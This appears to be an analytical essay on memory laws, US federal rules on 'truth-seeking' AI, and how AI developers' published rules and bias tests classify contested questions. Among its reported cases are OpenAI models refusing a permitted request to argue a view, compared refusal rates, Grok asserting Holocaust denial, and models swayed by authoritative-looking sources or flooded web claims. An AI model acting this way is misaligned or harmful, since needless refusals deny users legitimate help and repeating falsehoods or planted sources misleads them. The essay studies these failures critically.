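*Memory laws* protect an official account of the past. Germany, Austria, France and several other countries punish Holocaust denial. France's 1990 law covers denial of the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal defined in 1945. In 2001 the French parliament passed a law recognizing the Ottoman Empire's killing of Armenians from 1915 as genocide. In January 2012 it voted for prison terms of up to a year for denying any genocide that French law recognized.

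The French Constitutional Council struck down the 2012 law within weeks, objecting that parliament had punished people for disputing crimes that parliament itself had recognized and classified. The council upheld the 1990 law in 2016, partly because a court had established the Nazi crimes and partly because denying them incites antisemitism.

In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 10–7 that Switzerland had violated the freedom of expression of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at events there. The majority said it did not have to decide whether the killings were genocide. It found that Perinçek had not called for hatred, that Switzerland had no strong historical connection to the events, and that a criminal penalty was unnecessary to protect Armenians' dignity. It distinguished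 Holocaust denial, which it said countries may punish because, in places with a Nazi past, it inevitably promotes antisemitism and hostility to democracy, not mainly because the Holocaust is an established fact.

That reasoning allows the law to treat two historically settled events differently. Most genocide scholars regard the killing of the Armenians as genocide, and the seven dissenters called this self-evident. The court's reliance on place is awkward, since descendants of Armenian survivors live in Switzerland and denial hurts them regardless of where the killings occurred.

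A law that punishes only the denial of facts established by a court can still be abused. A 2014 Russian law punishes denial of facts established by the Nuremberg tribunal. In 2016 a Russian court used it to fine Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 rubles for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries had invaded Poland that September under a secret agreement. The court could cite the tribunal's authority to justify punishing a substantially true statement.

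Memory laws can also apply to what AI systems write. In November 2025, French prosecutors added Holocaust denial to an investigation of X after Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection. A developer should prevent such answers because they are false, even where they are legal. If a law required an assistant to state a falsehood, the developer could have it decline to answer and tell the user why.

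### The US order on "truth-seeking" AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that sets two requirements for the language models federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* means that models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that they must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

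The truth-seeking rule is sensible, and the order cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But the order takes a side while requiring neutrality. Its list of DEI content includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which both raise questions that researchers can study. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 percent more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and equivalent résumés. A model that reported this result would be following the truth-seeking rule, but an official could accuse it of breaking the neutrality rule.

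The budget director's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is more neutral than the order. It leaves the words "such as DEI" out of the neutrality rule. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, they may also ask for the results of tests that compare how the model answers paired political prompts, and ask how its instructions handle information that is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". A vendor that refuses to correct violations can lose its contract, and under the order it must then pay for the model's removal.

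Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires contracting officers to put an "Unbiased AI" clause into new contracts that mainly involve AI, and into existing ones where practicable. For now, it exempts the contractors that run the department's laboratories. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

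None of these documents lists the answers a model must give, and an official list would be much worse. The disclosure rules could help the public if agencies published what vendors told them. But a vendor might try to guess what officials want to hear. For example, it might soften its model's answer on vaccines and autism because the CDC now disputes that answer, although the truth-seeking rule gives no reason to do so.

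### When a government reverses a finding

In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding obliged the agency to regulate emissions from new cars. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the finding, saying that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question.

The Trump administration proposed to revoke the finding in July 2025, the same day the Department of Energy released a report by five researchers who argued that mainstream science exaggerates the danger. That September, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence and concluded that the harm from human greenhouse gas emissions was "beyond scientific dispute". The agency revoked the finding in February 2026, but its main argument was that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate cars to address global warming.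 Health and environmental groups sued.

Even if that argument is correct, the gases still warm the planet. An assistant should therefore treat whether greenhouse gases are harmful and whether the American government currently regulates them as harmful as separate questions, since the revocation changes only the answer to the second.

A declaration is *legitimate* if the people who made it had legal authority, heard objections, gave reasons and can be overruled by someone independent. It is *credible* as evidence if they would probably have declared something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. A careful court might accept it 85 percent of the time if it were true and 15 percent if it were false, so a ruling for the claim raises its probability to 85 percent. An official who has promised voters a particular answer might announce it 95 percent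 of the time if it were true and 90 percent if it were false. His announcement raises the probability only to 51 percent, even if he had the legal authority to make it.

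## How do AI developers and their models draw the line today?

A developer that doesn't want its assistant to repeat every official declaration has to write its own rule for telling settled questions from open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed rules, and both rules rely on undefined terms.

### Anthropic's appeal to consensus

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a new statement of principles on January 21, 2026, and uses it directly in training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

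Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Experts agree that vaccines don't cause autism, but only 68 percent of American adults call the claim that they do false, so the question is settled by expert consensus and open by public consensus. Relying on experts makes sense for facts, but morality has no obvious experts, and public agreement is an unreliable moral guide because it once protected slavery.

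The same passage contains two other tests. Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward balanced information on "political questions", which resembles Hess and McAvoy's test of whether a question has traction in public life. Anthropic also describes political and religious subjects as ones on which "reasonable people disagree", which is close to the epistemic criterion. The tests conflict on whether vaccines cause autism, where specialists agree but politicians don't. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, so it presumably wants Claude to answer that question directly, but Claude has to infer this by combining several instructions.

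The constitution is clearer about official bodies. Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Under this rule, Claude's answer on vaccines and autism should not have changed when the CDC revised its page. A model following the same rule in March 2020 could have warned users that COVID-19 might be airborne. But a model that misread the evidence could use the rule to contradict a health agency that was right.

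Whether Claude treats a question as contested also affects what *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change. Anthropic lets them turn off balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for instance to help users practice for a debate, but they can't have Claude give false information that could deceive users or endanger their health. If an anti-vaccine group built a chatbot on Claude, it might ask for one-sided answers under the first rule, and Claude would have to recognize that the second one applies.

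### OpenAI's kinds of question

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), treats factual and moral questions differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the models should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

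There are two exceptions. When a user asks about "fundamental human rights violations", for example by asking whether slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that such violations are wrong. And when a question involves no "moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", the model should answer plainly.

OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an opposing perspective valid. One of its examples, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, has an obvious answer even without a rule. If "valid" means "reasonable", OpenAI is using the epistemic criterion, and the model still has to judge which views are reasonable.

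OpenAI also asks its models to give views attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, as when many people accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Wikipedia's due-weight rule avoids this conflict by counting only views in reliable sources.

The human-rights exception handles slavery better than a consensus test does, because it doesn't depend on how many people agree. Anthropic has no equivalent rule. The University of Oxford (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution doesn't explicitly mention human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

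OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the rules in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes mention no change to the treatment of factual and moral questions, but the August update clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". To apply this rule, a model must first decide whether a premise is false or only unsupported. A user who asks why vaccines cause autism is relying on a false claim and needs a correction. One who asks why fluoride at 0.7 mg/L lowers children's IQ is relying on an unproven claim and needs an explanation of what researchers don't yet know.

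### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's 2024 overview of its Gemini app said the model should offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics, such as politics and religion. The rule is based on a question's subject, so it gives little guidance when politicians argue about a scientific finding. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue, but it didn't define "contentious".

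In 2025, xAI published instructions for its model Grok to research controversial questions by looking for sources that represent all parties. xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. For a question about vaccines and autism, sources representing all parties would include anti-vaccine groups. Grok could still reject their claims as poorly substantiated, but the instructions don't specify how much evidence a claim needs.

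### Applying the rules to the three examples

The answers below follow from the published wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, though a model may not answer this way in practice.

| Test | Vaccines and autism | Fluoridation | Same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: is there empirical or moral consensus? | Yes among experts, no among the public | Yes on some dental benefit, no on low-dose harm or consent | No |
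| Anthropic: is it a political question? | Yes, in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: which answer has the strongest scientific support? | Vaccines don't cause autism | No single answer covers the whole question | Doesn't apply |
| OpenAI: is it about a fundamental human rights violation? | No | Some opponents would say so | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the human-rights exception covers same-sex marriage, because human rights courts have taken different positions. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised governments to let same-sex couples marry. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to legally recognize these couples but doesn't require them to allow same-sex marriage. OpenAI doesn't name an authority for its models to follow. If the exception doesn't apply, same-sex marriage is a moral question like euthanasia, and the model should not take a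 stance.

Fluoridation raises questions of both fact and value, so OpenAI's rule works only if the model separates them first. Anthropic's wording covers a mixed question more easily, because it calls for several perspectives when consensus is lacking on either the facts or the values. But a model that applied this wording to the whole question might also present the dental benefit as a matter of opinion.

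### How the companies test for political bias

In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approached a topic from opposing political sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. To count as even-handed, a model had to give both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

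Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5 because the Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none, though Gemini had none either.

When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of the pairs. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. The scores therefore don't depend much on which model grades the answers, but two models trained on much the same text could misjudge balance in the same way.

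Anthropic's test also treats every topic on its list as contested, which is a bigger problem. Suppose 15 of the 150 topics were settled, and each topic had the same number of prompts. A model that was even-handed on the open topics and favored the right answer on the settled ones would score 90 percent, while a model that was even-handed on all 150, giving false balance on the settled ones, would score 100. The top four models are only three points apart, so replacing five topics could change their order. Anthropic published its prompts, so outsiders can examine the list, but it gave no rule for deciding which topics belong there.

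A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
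- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favoring one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than theirs. All the models did better on neutral questions than on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones.

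OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of major American parties and from "culturally salient issues". This is close to Hess and McAvoy's test for policy questions, but a party can also take a position on a settled fact. OpenAI's grader penalizes one-sidedness only where other views are legitimate, and it determines which views are legitimate partly from reference answers that OpenAI wrote. If OpenAI and the grader both misclassify a question, the error won't show up in the score.

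OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

The choice of prompts may also explain a large difference in reported refusal rates. Meta said Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of prompts on debated political and social topics, while Anthropic measured 9 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

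Academic researchers have tried taking topics from users instead. IssueBench, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2025, covers 212 political issues that came up in real conversations with chatbots. They found that different models had very similar biases, and that on a subset of issues the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. A list like this reflects which issues people ask about, but doesn't show whether those issues are genuinely contested.

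### When models interpret the rules

In a 2025 study, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on requests that bring a developer's principles into conflict. They found more than 70,000 scenarios in which the models behaved very differently from one another. This disagreement often indicated that the written rules were contradictory or ambiguous.

In one scenario, a user asked for an argument that vaccines do more harm than good, and all the OpenAI models refused. OpenAI tells its models to generally present "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" on request, and even includes an example of a model complying when a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The refusals are consistent with OpenAI's rules only if the models treated the vaccine claim as outside the range of opinion, or gave priority to another rule, such as one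 about preventing harm.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a model classifies a question, and so is agreement to write the argument. A debate coach can write the case for a view she thinks is plainly false, and Anthropic's constitution treats an essay that a user requests as a performance, not as Claude's own claim. Researchers would learn more by asking the model directly whether vaccines do more harm than good and checking whether it presents the rival answers as equals.

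Models don't always follow their developers' rules, even when the rules are clear. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own specifications, using each developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The statements cover all kinds of behavior, so the rate for contested questions could be higher or lower.

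### How arguments and sources move models

In 2025, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov created MillStone, a benchmark that measures how much outside arguments change a model's stance on controversial issues. They gave nine leading models arguments for opposite sides. On most issues the models were open to changing their stance, and an authoritative source could easily sway them.

This openness is often good, because a model should change its answer when it finds better evidence. But the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism also has most of the outward signs of an authoritative source. Someone could also exploit this openness by flooding the web with a claim, if that made the claim look well supported in search results.

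In 2024 Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied which features of a source influence a model's answer. They collected web pages that gave conflicting answers to controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A page that repeats the user's wording could therefore influence the answer more than a careful review that doesn't.

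Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, and newer ones may assess sources better.

### Who labels a question as controversial?

Researchers also need lists of controversial questions, which they have compiled in several ways. In 2023, David Sun and colleagues had human annotators label questions from the website Quora for a dataset called DELPHI. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 propose controversial questions, then kept the ones for which they could find web pages on both sides. Other researchers have used Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which records the subjects that editors repeatedly fight over.

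All of these methods detect disagreement, so they are closer to the behavioral criterion than to the epistemic one. Finding web pages on both sides is an especially weak test, since almost any settled question would pass it.

Myungha Jang, Shiri Dori-Hacohen and James Allan made the behavioral criterion precise in 2017. They defined *contention* as the probability that two people chosen at random from a population hold conflicting views. If a share *a* of the population takes one side and a share *b* takes the other, the probability is 2 × *a* × *b*. Applying this formula to recent polls of American adults gives:

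| Question | One side | Other side | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | 13% | 68% | 18% |
| Do you support fluoridation? | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Should same-sex marriage be legal? | 65% | At most 35% | At most 46% |

Contention has the advantage of depending on the population, so a question can be controversial in one country and not in another. But the question of vaccines and autism gets nearly the same contention score as fluoridation, because so many people have no view on fluoridation. A model that learned from these scores to present both sides when contention is above 20 percent would classify both questions correctly, but only by luck, since a small change in the polls could reverse either result without any new evidence.

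Using a model's own estimate of public opinion could add another error. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with those of Americans in Pew surveys. One OpenAI model assigned more than 99 percent probability to approving of President Biden, while the public was divided. A system that used those probabilities to measure controversy would have rated the question as almost uncontroversial.

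A more useful dataset would have separate labels for public disagreement, disagreement among specialists and dependence on values. Whether vaccines cause autism would then rate high only on public disagreement, while fluoridation would also rate high on dependence on values because it raises the question of consent. Different people should probably provide each label, because an annotator who knows that neighbors disagree about fluoride may not know whether toxicologists do.

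### Does the same question always get the same answer?

In 2024 Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang tested whether models give consistent answers to about 8,000 value-laden questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were fairly consistent across rewordings and translations. They were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving.

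This suggests an easy way to find questions a model is uncertain about, but inconsistency doesn't show that a question is open. A model might change its answer on an obscure matter of fact because it hasn't learned the answer. It might also give the same wrong answer in every language because all its sources share the error.

In another 2024 study, Röttger and colleagues compared models' answers to a popular multiple-choice political test with their answers to open-ended versions of the same questions. Models often answered differently when they didn't have to choose an option, and small changes in wording also affected the results. A test that requires choosing an option can't show whether a model would normally have presented the question as unsettled.

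Answers can also change as developers update a model. James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to imitate survey respondents and rate political and social groups. Its average ratings were close to those of real people, but its individual ratings varied too little, so they understated disagreement. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over three months. Such a change is harmless if it reflects better evidence, but users can't tell whether it does unless the developer explains it.

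A developer could check all of this before releasing a model by asking each question in several wordings and languages, with and without web search, and comparing the results with the previous version's. If a question's classification changed, an employee would look for new evidence or arguments that justified the change. If the new version presented a link between vaccines and autism as an open question only when the CDC page appeared in its search results, the developer would have found an error to correct.
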